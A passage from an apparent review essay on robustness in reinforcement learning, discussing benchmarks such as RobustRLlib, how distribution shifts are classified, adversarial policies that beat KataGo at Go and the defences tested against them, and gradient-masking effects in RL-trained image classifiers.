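| Hopper | 3,675 | 1,037 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,287 | 3,473 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
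| HalfCheetah | 3,619 | 3,337 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 3,647 | 2,659 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Even without the standard objective, BARPO beat adversarial training on both natural and worst-case return for every robot. The worst-case lead is more telling because adversarial training is meant to improve that measure. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training had a natural return of 1,412, while BARPO earned 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 in the worst case, so robustness did not require such a low natural return. For these robots, much of the apparent trade-off came from the training method.

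Neither the standard objective nor the search for the most disruptive observation explains the gain by itself. When Li, Lv and colleagues added the standard objective to training against the strongest adversary, the return on HalfCheetah without an attack rose to 4,997, but the worst case improved by less than 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' defence for such robots uses almost the same search but penalises the change in action probabilities. On HalfCheetah, it earned 4,780 without an attack and 1,443 in the worst case.

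BARPO also did well on a simulated humanoid with 348 sensor readings. It scored 6,615 without an attack and at least 6,031 under four attacks. Standard training scored 5,227 without an attack but fell to 910 under attack, while adversarial training scored only 551 even without an attack. These tests did not include the two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which were often the most harmful to the other simulated robots.

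Some trade-off remains. On HalfCheetah, changing the weight of the adversarial part gives a choice between quite different agents.

| Weight of the adversarial part | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 | 3,436 |

Under the worst attack, the full method also lost 34 to 64 per cent of its return on the four robots, whereas a policy that satisfied the consistency theorem would lose nothing. Training may still be stopping short of the best policy, but the theorem may also not apply to these robots. Their actions are continuous forces, and the best force usually changes slightly with any change in position or speed, so the assumption that a disturbance leaves the best action exactly the same fails almost everywhere. The resulting losses may still be small if the values vary smoothly, but how small is an open question,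 and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Robustness and flatness

Li, Lv and colleagues also report a link between robustness and generalisation. They use "generalisation" to mean flatness, which is how little the return changes when the network's weights change slightly. Many researchers associate flatness with better performance on new data in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples.

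They derive a limit on how sharply the return can curve around a stopping point. Let $H_\theta$ be the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the agent's weights, and $C$ the limit on its squared size under standard training. For adversarial training, the result amounts to

$$\|H_\theta\|^2\;\le\;C\,\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $x$, between 0 and 1, grows with how sharply the return curves as the adversary changes its disturbance. At $x=0.5$ the limit is the same as for standard training. At $x=0.1$ it is nine times lower, and at $x=0.9$ nine times higher. Li, Lv and colleagues conclude that strong robustness preserves or improves generalisation, and that weak robustness can damage it.

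This is weak support for the claim. A higher limit on the curvature does not mean that the curvature is higher. The theorem also assumes that the return curves too sharply in every direction for gradient steps without noise ever to settle at the stopping point. This assumption excludes the flat policies that the theorem is supposed to favour. Above all, flatness concerns small changes to the network, while generalisation as Kirk and colleagues define it concerns changes to the environment. Li, Lv and colleagues did not test their agents in environments absent from training.

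### Agreement within one environment

The consistency theorem compares natural and robust return in one environment, with fixed rewards and dynamics. Suppose a car learns to take a bend on a dry road. It earns a reward of 1 at 80 km/h and 0.8 at 50 km/h, and an error of a few centimetres in its measured position does not change which speed is better. Always taking the bend at 80 km/h is therefore both the Bellman-optimal policy and an optimal robust policy. On ice, the trained car still takes the bend at 80 km/h, so it crashes and earns 0 even without an attacker, while driving at 50 km/h would still earn 0.8.

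The consistency assumption holds on both the dry road and the ice, since on each the same speed is best at every nearby position. However, $Q^*$ differs between the two roads, and the assumption does not limit how much.

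## The view that each method protects only against the changes it was built for

A car that copes with small errors in its measured position can still crash on ice, because a false reading and a slippery road are different changes. Some researchers expect most cases to be like this. They think "robustness" names many properties, one for each kind of change, and that an agent can have any of them without the others.

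A worst-case guarantee holds only for the changes in its stated set, so a weak form of this view is true by definition. The stronger claim, that a method brings no benefit in practice against changes it was not built for, is empirical, because a policy may do well under changes its guarantee does not cover. Testing this claim requires evaluating many methods under many kinds of change.

### Where a change can enter

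Wibowo and colleagues derive their list of possible changes from the probability of everything that happens in one step: the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. This probability is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A different mechanism produces each factor, and any factor can change while the others stay the same. The factor $p(s)$ matters only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. Chen and colleagues add timing and the meaning of the scene, which makes seven places where a change can occur.

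| Where the change enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot starts on the other side of the room |
| Observation | Someone has tilted the camera |
| Action | A motor delivers less force than the policy commands |
| Dynamics | The floor is slippery |
| Reward | Hitting an obstacle costs less than before |
| Timing | Commands take effect 50 milliseconds late |
| Meaning of the scene | The goal has moved, or its colour no longer marks it |

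The boundaries between kinds of change are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues count motor noise as a change of dynamics, because the policy still chooses the same action, and reserve the action factor for changes in how a computer runs the policy, such as rounding its numbers. They also count a repainted background as a change of starting state, a moving lamp as a change of dynamics and a tilted camera as a change of observation, although all three change the image the agent receives. Anyone who claims that each kind of change has its own form of robustness therefore has to say how finely to divide the kinds.

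The agent may also be unable to tell what kind of change has occurred. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70 per cent of episodes and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30 per cent, but the camera mirrors the picture. Its first observation shows "left" in 70 per cent of episodes both times, so it can detect the two changes only by moving.

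### Rankings that reverse

Wibowo and colleagues sorted published results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that act from camera images, by where each change entered. In its tasks for a simulated robot hand, the ranking of two methods designed for visual generalisation depended on the change. Under a strong change of colours, PIE-G lost 30 per cent of its success rate and SGQN lost 64 per cent. When the camera moved a long way, PIE-G lost 81 per cent and SGQN lost 43 per cent. These losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs.

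Robustness to a changed starting state is not a single property either. Wibowo and colleagues class both a mild change of weather and new road layouts as changes of starting state. In a driving task, a method called SVEA did 8 per cent better under the mild change of weather than in training, but lost 96 per cent of its return on new road layouts.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. In its tests, PPO scored 5,751 on the half-cheetah task without noise. Random noise in the observations cut the score to 901, while noise of the same numerical size in the actions cut it only to 3,790. Noise of the same numerical size may disturb observations and actions to different degrees, so the comparison cannot show that PPO is inherently better at handling faulty motors than faulty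 sensors.

One of their other results fits the view that methods protect against the changes they target. RSC, a method designed for misleading correlations, kept a steadier reward than two other robust methods in tasks where a misleading feature, such as an object's colour, varied together with its position. But in another result, PPO agents that trained with noisy rewards earned 6,812 when tested without noise, 18 per cent more than agents that trained with accurate rewards. The noise had improved ordinary performance, as adversarial pushes did for some of the robots of Pinto and colleagues.

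Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which an agent had to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid. They changed one component after 250 of 400 episodes and let the agent keep learning. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the success rate after the change, the success rate at the end and the speed of recovery. When the obstacles began to move, deep Q-learning scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell, PPO scored 0.73 and deep Q-learning 0.53.

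This is weak evidence about robust methods because neither algorithm has a defence, the results varied widely over five runs, and the score mostly reflects how well an agent relearns. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of each change separately, but calculate it from a 50-episode moving average. One new episode can move that average by at most 0.02, so the experiment could not have detected a sudden collapse.

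### How RobustRLlib compares methods

Chen and colleagues released the widest comparison so far, RobustRLlib, in October 2026. It contains 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones. None of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks they list evaluated more than four robust methods. Some of the methods in RobustRLlib learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded steps. The table describes some of the robust methods.

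| Method | What it adds to training | Stated target |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, from Pinto and colleagues | An adversary that pushes the robot | Dynamics |
| Domain randomisation | New physical settings, such as gravity, in each episode | Dynamics |
| ATLA | A second learner that falsifies the observations | Observation |
| ATLA-SA | ATLA, a penalty on unstable choices and a memory of 100 steps | Observation |
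| RSC | Rewritten experience that breaks misleading correlations | Meaning of the scene |
| RORL (offline) | Pressure to act alike around each recorded state | Observation |
| FWM (offline) | Possible futures from a learned model of the dynamics | Dynamics |

The benchmark has 273 disturbance settings in three groups. The largest group has 220 settings, which change one thing at a time at four levels of strength. For example, gravity for the walking robots is 10 per cent too high or too low at the mildest level and 40 per cent at the strongest. Another 44 settings apply only to the hopper and cover noise, attacks on observations, weak motors, pushes and delays. The last 9 make several changes at once.

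In the standard tasks, Chen and colleagues train each method from five random starts, freeze the policy and run it for 20 episodes in each setting. Disturbed rewards are an exception, because they cannot affect a frozen policy. These act during training instead. To compare tasks with different rewards, Chen and colleagues convert the average return $\bar R$ into a score:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

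The lower reference $R_{\min}$ usually comes from a policy that acts at random, and the upper reference from an expert or a well-trained agent. On the hopper, the two references are −20 and 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Chen and colleagues average the scores over the settings for each factor, then over the factors in each task, and finally over the tasks.

### A lead that narrows

In the 220 settings, 14 robust methods had a higher average score than the 6 standard ones at every strength of change. The lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest, but both groups' scores also fell, so the relative advantage of robust training may not have shrunk. For example, a lead of 10.3 over a score of 60 and one of 5.1 over a score of 30 would both be about 17 per cent.

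The pooled lead also mixes the effect of a defence with the strength of the underlying learning algorithm. Three offline methods that use generative models, including FWM, scored 9.8 points more than the average standard method. But all three build on an algorithm called IQL and scored only 2.5 points more than IQL alone, so most of their apparent advantage came from IQL.

Comparing each method with its own base algorithm is therefore fairer. Chen and colleagues report the gains over the base algorithm by family, for the methods that have a matching one.

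| Methods | Stated target | Gain over base | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC, online | Observation or meaning of the scene | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| RARL and domain randomisation, online | Dynamics | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| ATLA, offline | Observation | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| RSC, offline | Meaning of the scene | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Three generative methods, offline | Dynamics | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

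These figures are the best evidence against the bolder form of the view, because all but 8 of the 220 settings change the physics of the robot or its surroundings. The three online methods in the top row were designed for other purposes, yet they gained nearly as much under these changes as the methods designed to handle them. In the offline setting, a defence against false observations gained 3.8 points, while the methods that target dynamics may have gained nothing.

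Longer training may explain part of the online result. The ATLA and ATLA-SA agents trained for about 5 million steps, and the PPO agents for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too. The offline version of ATLA had the same number of updates as IQL, so its gain is harder to attribute to longer training, but that gain comes from only one method.

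### What a stated target predicts

In the hopper settings, domain randomisation scored highest of the online methods under changed dynamics, and ATLA-SA scored highest under false observations. These are the methods' stated targets, but domain randomisation also led when commands or readings arrived late, and ATLA-SA also led when something altered the actions. Among offline methods, the leader varied with the kind of change. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it is strongest.

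No method led everywhere, which counts against the view that robustness is a single property. But ATLA-SA had an advantage under altered actions, which it wasn't built for, and this suggests that a method can protect against more than its target.

Some of the carry-over has a plausible explanation. A delay and a heavier leg both make the body respond to a command later or less than the policy expects, so training with one may help with the other. ATLA-SA's memory lets it detect any disturbance that persists, whether it comes from a sensor or a motor, so the wider benefit may come from the memory rather than from the training against false observations. Chen and colleagues did not test these parts separately, and a ranking on one simulated robot may not hold for others.

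Protection against one change can also fail to carry over to another of the same kind. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents an offline method built for changed dynamics. The method did well against one such change, an adversary that moved the robot, after each step, to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. Under the strongest version of this attack, it lost 37.9 per cent of its performance, while two rival methods lost 73.6 and 84.0 per cent. It coped less well with another change in dynamics, altered body shapes, which its designers attribute to the absence of such changes from the training data.

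How robust a method appears also depends on what is measured. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer and tested it with unfamiliar friction, masses and delays. Domain randomisation and a method called SPiDR both opened the drawer 99.6 per cent of the time, so they would seem equally robust if only the task were measured. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within a set budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while domain randomisation did so in none.

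### Several changes at once

Real robots rarely face one change at a time. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under several changes at once. For the hopper, they altered friction, mass and motor strength, applied pushes, added motor noise and delayed commands. For an arm that pushes an object, the changes included sensor noise and a goal 25 centimetres from its usual place. Both methods scored less than half of their undisturbed scores on both tasks.

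Changed dynamics lowered the score most in each task, but the second most harmful change differed. Late commands reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds, because a robot that balances on one leg falls if it reacts late. Moving the goal reduced the arm's score by about a quarter.

The combined settings are much harsher than the individual changes, so the low scores do not prove that the changes make each other worse. Some of the individual changes are also extreme. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's segments could be anything from 0.03 to 32 times its normal value. The result does show that scoring best on a benchmark of single changes does not guarantee that a method will cope with a realistic mixture of them.

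Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, designed an experiment that can separate the effect of combining changes from the effect of each change alone. They tested six vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In each of 400 starting situations in simulated table-top tasks, Sawada and Kasahara changed the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of movements and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all together.

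The results for single changes were very uneven. At the strongest level, a policy called UniVLA succeeded in 88.8 per cent of situations with different lighting and in 3.8 per cent with a different camera position. But failures under different changes were not independent. If $S_a$ is the success rate under change $a$, then with independent failures a share

$$S_{\text{indep}}=\prod_{a=1}^{6}S_a$$

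of the situations would survive all six separate tests. The true share was higher for five of the policies at every level of strength, by 4.6 points in one case. Failures tended to fall on the same situations, perhaps because some situations leave little room for any error.

Combining the six changes altered many outcomes in both directions. At the middle level, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each change alone but failed under all six together in 13.5 per cent of situations. In another 13.75 per cent, it failed at least one separate test but succeeded under the combination. These differences almost cancel, so the total success rate is close to what the separate tests predicted, even though more than a quarter of the individual predictions were wrong.

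The separate tests still predicted failure under the combination to some extent. For another policy, VLA-JEPA, at the mildest level, the reported rates imply that 352 of the 400 situations passed all six tests, and 39 of these (11 per cent) failed under the combination. Of the 48 that had failed at least one test, 13 (27 per cent) failed under the combination. Situations that had failed at least one test were therefore more than twice as likely to fail under the combination, but three quarters of the combined failures came in situations that had passed every test.

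Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA's movements are partly random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs and found similar rates, but chance alone would also produce similar rates. OpenVLA-OFT has no such randomness, so its reversals are better evidence that the combination matters.

Chen and colleagues ran a related test on one vision-language-action policy, which they had trained on demonstrations to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. At the strongest level of each change, the policy kept 95% of its undisturbed performance when gravity changed and 33% when the image was blurred. Changing the brightness altered the image about seven times as much as blurring it did, but barely reduced performance. These figures measure how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, and an arm can drift from the recording and still complete the task.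 In contrast, the adversarially trained agent that Korkmaz tested on BankHeist withstood blur but collapsed when the brightness and contrast changed. How much a change harms performance therefore depends on the policy as well as on the change.

### A fixed rule against learned agents

If a learned policy copes only with changes that resemble its training, a simple rule with no training might perform better in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested this on a cloud computing problem in which a controller adds or removes identical copies of a web service as traffic changes. The controller must run enough copies to keep the service fast without wasting money on extra ones.

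Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared six deep reinforcement learning algorithms with a rule that aims to keep processors 70 per cent busy. The rule multiplies the current number of copies by the processor use, divides by 70 and rounds up. Three copies at 90 per cent give 3.86, so the rule runs four. The researchers trained each algorithm for 50,000 steps, from five random starts, on traffic that rose and fell at random. They then tested the agents on this traffic and five other patterns without further training.

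The table shows the rule and two of the better learners, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). A violation is a moment when the service is too slow or fails too often.

| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | SAC: violations | PPO: extra cost over rule | SAC: extra cost over rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
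| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

The rule was cheaper than both on every pattern and had no violations on the three predictable ones. Two other algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, failed badly on most patterns, and DDPG always ran a single copy, whatever the traffic. But under random bursts the rule had more violations than PPO, SAC and two further learners, because it adds copies only after the load has risen. On sudden spikes, the detailed results show the rule ahead of the best agents, although the abstract says it was behind them.

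The rule transfers to new traffic because, in the simulator, processor use rises linearly with the number of requests per copy. The rule's one input therefore measures load correctly on any traffic. The rule could fail if this relation changed, for example if requests waited on a slow database without using the processor.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues use the term "transfer tax" for the extra resource cost of the agents that generalise better. For example, SAC had fewer violations than PPO under random bursts, but its resource cost was 19 per cent higher. The tax compares different algorithms, so it does not measure what a single agent loses when it moves to new traffic.

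Much of this extra cost has little to do with transfer, since SAC already cost 14 per cent more than PPO on the traffic used in training because it keeps more spare copies running everywhere. PPO's violations also rose only slightly with unfamiliar bursts, from 12.6 to 13.7. The "tax" looks more like the cost of a safety margin, which did not always help. On the sudden spike, SAC cost 30 per cent more than PPO and had almost the same number of violations.

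## Whether a defence against known attacks holds against new ones

In the cloud computing test, the traffic was the same whichever controller was running, but an attacker can study the finished agent before choosing an attack. A defence therefore has to work against attacks that did not exist when its designer built it. This means security depends on a kind of generalisation, from the attacks used in training to later ones.

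If worst-case training prepares agents for unfamiliar conditions, a defended agent should resist new attacks almost as well as old ones. But new attacks should succeed if each method protects only against the changes it was built for.

A defence can perform well on average across attacks and still leave an agent insecure. An agent might withstand 999 of 1,000 possible attacks and still lose every game to an attacker who finds the remaining one.

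An adversarial policy is trained to make one particular opponent fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such policies against simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo and penalty shootouts by playing old versions of their opponents. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) describe adversaries that unbalanced the other robot just by falling over and curling into a ball. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a robot against its adversary, the robot resisted that adversary but lost to a newly trained one. It also did worse against ordinary opponents.

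These robots played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Researchers tested this explanation in the board game Go, which computers play far better than people.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to enclose territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores continuations before each move. Researchers measure search effort in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

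Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against it as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, the victim.
2. Start an adversary with random weights, let it play the victim many times, and train it only on its own moves.
3. During the adversary's search, use the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give the victim more search.

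The attacker can query the victim's network but cannot see its weights. The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules.

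Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary won in a completely different way.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

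KataGo's great skill against ordinary opponents did not make it secure. The adversary that defeats it is weak enough at Go for amateurs to beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90 per cent of games.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

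The first defence was training on hand-made positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

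Tseng and colleagues attacked versions with more than twice as much of this training. One adversary beat the December 2023 version with another cyclic attack. A second used a new attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but a further cyclic adversary still beat the May 2024 version.

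The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victims quickly learned to beat their current adversary in over 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and they could still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary beat the last victim in most games at 4,096 visits. A fresh adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained outside the nine rounds also beat that victim, though at fewer visits.

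The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging groups, which failed on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, and Tseng and colleagues trained the first Go program based on one to reach professional level. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

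The table gives the win rates of the adversaries trained against each program. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, and any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
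| Hand-made positions, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds (fresh adversary) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds (last adversary) | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
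| Nine rounds (last adversary) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences made attacks harder. The fresh adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original attack had won 97 per cent at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. More search helped every defended program for which the table gives two search levels, but made none of them safe.

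Comparing the attackers' compute with the defenders' needs some care, because most of the compute behind the second defence went into KataGo's earlier, ordinary training. The defence's nine rounds added only about 6,600 GPU-days, and the fresh adversary took 1,401, or about a fifth of that. The attacker's share looks so large for the transformer because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the existing adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, still less than training the transformer.

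The nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo that the defence started from beat the defended version in 66 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness, but they point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between the two, since perfect play would be both strong and robust. The loss therefore came from the training, as Li and colleagues argue for other agents. The improved training still did not produce a secure player.

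### Why the same pattern kept working

The defence against the cyclic attack is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. A person can learn this in a minute, and amateurs who know it defend successfully almost every time. The defended programs were trained on many rings but seem to have learned only how to handle rings like those.

The successful attacks differed in details that hardly matter to a human player. The adversary that beat the May 2024 program made a larger, oblong ring, while the last adversary of the nine rounds tended to use a very small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacked programs did not generalise smoothly from one variant to the next, even though the variants all belonged to a single class of attack.

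The training also included few different attacks. Each round produced one adversary, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The nine adversaries covered only a small sample of the possible rings, and each started from the one before, so they were probably more alike than independent attacks.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, convolution is unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. When both players use the same network, they have the same weaknesses. If neither can attack a ring effectively, rings never lose games, so training doesn't correct how the network evaluates them.

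A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested one against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. Fixed positions are also an easier test than an adversary trained against the new network.

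A secure Go program may still be possible. Because a program can learn to resist any one attack with little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, if researchers can find faster ways to produce them. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, which would remove the attackers' advantage of facing a fixed target.

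### Smaller games and simulated robots

Training against varied opponents has worked better in simpler settings. Czempin and Gleave trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then froze the agent and measured how long a new adversary had to train to beat it.

In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost, on average, to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million. Training an agent against 80 opponents nearly doubled the number of steps an adversary needed to beat it, but adversaries that kept training still won eventually. Each opponent trained for as long as the agent, so the defender needed about 80 times as much computation.

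The defence needed far fewer opponents in Simple Push, where one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for. After the victim had trained against two opponents, an adversary had to train for at least as long as the victim before it did better than an ordinary opponent. Using 16 opponents worked no better. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the number of strategies, since Simple Push allows only a handful and Laser Tag allows many variations. They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on the number of strategies than on the size of the game. Each new kind of ring seems to have been almost a new strategy for KataGo's network.

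*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) found that agents playing the video game Pong were harder to beat if they had trained against their own past versions. A standard Q-learning agent, trained for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent, had learned one shot that this opponent could not return. A new opponent trained against the frozen agent was winning with the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps. Among the agents trained against their own past versions, later ones were more robust than earlier ones.

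These agents also beat the standard one by about 20 points on average, after at most 25 million steps of training. The ball's landing point was easier to predict from activity inside their networks, which suggests that they had learned more about the game. Training against an adversary improved both robustness and ordinary skill here, unlike in Korkmaz's Atari tests.

The Pong result is consistent with the Go result because the two agents had been trained differently. The standard Pong agent had met only one opponent, and the remedy was self-play. KataGo had trained by self-play from the beginning, so self-play had already failed to remove its remaining weaknesses.

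Czempin and Gleave describe work by Vinitsky and colleagues, who trained controllers against a population of adversaries that disturbed the dynamics. The controllers coped better with disturbances held back for testing and with adversaries from other training runs. Those adversaries had not trained against the finished controllers, so the test measures generalisation to unfamiliar attacks but not security against an adaptive attacker.

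An old attack can also fail because the agent has changed. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker to alter a simulated robot's movements and steer it to the wrong goal. Retraining the robot under attack cut the wrong goals it reached from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode, but also cut the correct goals it reached without an attack from 11.5 to 9.4. Lee and colleagues expected an existing attacker to work poorly on a substantially retrained policy and to need retraining itself. Some of the apparent gain in security may therefore disappear once the attacker is retrained, while the loss in ordinary performance remains until the policy changes again.

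### When an attack fails but the weakness remains

Many attacks on images use gradients. An attacker who knows the network calculates which small change to the pixels would increase its error fastest, makes that change, and repeats the calculation. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps the total change within a set limit. If the gradients are misleading, PGD may fail even though some images within the limit would fool the network.

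In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found such a case in image classifiers. They trained some classifiers on the correct labels, in the usual supervised way, and others by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement version, the classifier guessed a label, at random about half the time, and received a reward of 1 if it was right. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with and without adversarial training. The last two attacks come from a separate set of tests, so results are best compared within a row.

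| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| PGD using the classifier's own gradients | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| PGD images made for the supervised classifier | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| Square, a random search without gradients | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |

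Reinforcement learning raised the classifier's accuracy under PGD attack from 5 to 56 per cent. But its accuracy was only 8 per cent on images made to fool the supervised classifier. PGD had missed such images because it follows the gradients of the classifier it attacks, and the reinforcement-trained classifier's gradients did not lead to them.

Zou and colleagues explain this by the direction of the attacker's steps. If step $t$ has length $\ell_t$ and direction $u_t$, the distance $R$ covered after all the steps satisfies

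$$R^2=\sum_t \ell_t^2+2\sum_{i<j}\ell_i\ell_j\,\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$$

where $\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$ is 1 for two steps in the same direction, 0 for steps at right angles and −1 for opposite steps. Their PGD attack used 250 steps of length 0.3 and a limit of 7. Steps in a constant direction would reach the limit after 24 steps. If all the steps were at right angles to one another, 250 of them would cover only $0.3\sqrt{250}\approx4.7$. For the supervised classifier, the similarity between consecutive gradients was about 0.8. For the reinforcement-trained one it fell as low as −0.2, so the attacker kept partly undoing the previous step.

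The results under PGD were also misleading about which defence was stronger. Reinforcement learning alone did better under PGD than reinforcement learning with adversarial training, but much worse under every other attack in the table. The combination therefore seems to give some real protection, although Zou and colleagues did not test an attack designed for classifiers trained this way.

These classifiers make a single decision, so the effect may not appear in every agent trained by reinforcement learning. Gradient attacks easily defeated ordinary Q-learning agents on Atari, whose scores collapsed when each pixel changed by one shade. The effect is a greater concern when a defence seems to defeat such attacks. A careful evaluation would also use attacks prepared on a substitute network, searches that need no gradients, and an attacker trained against the finished agent.

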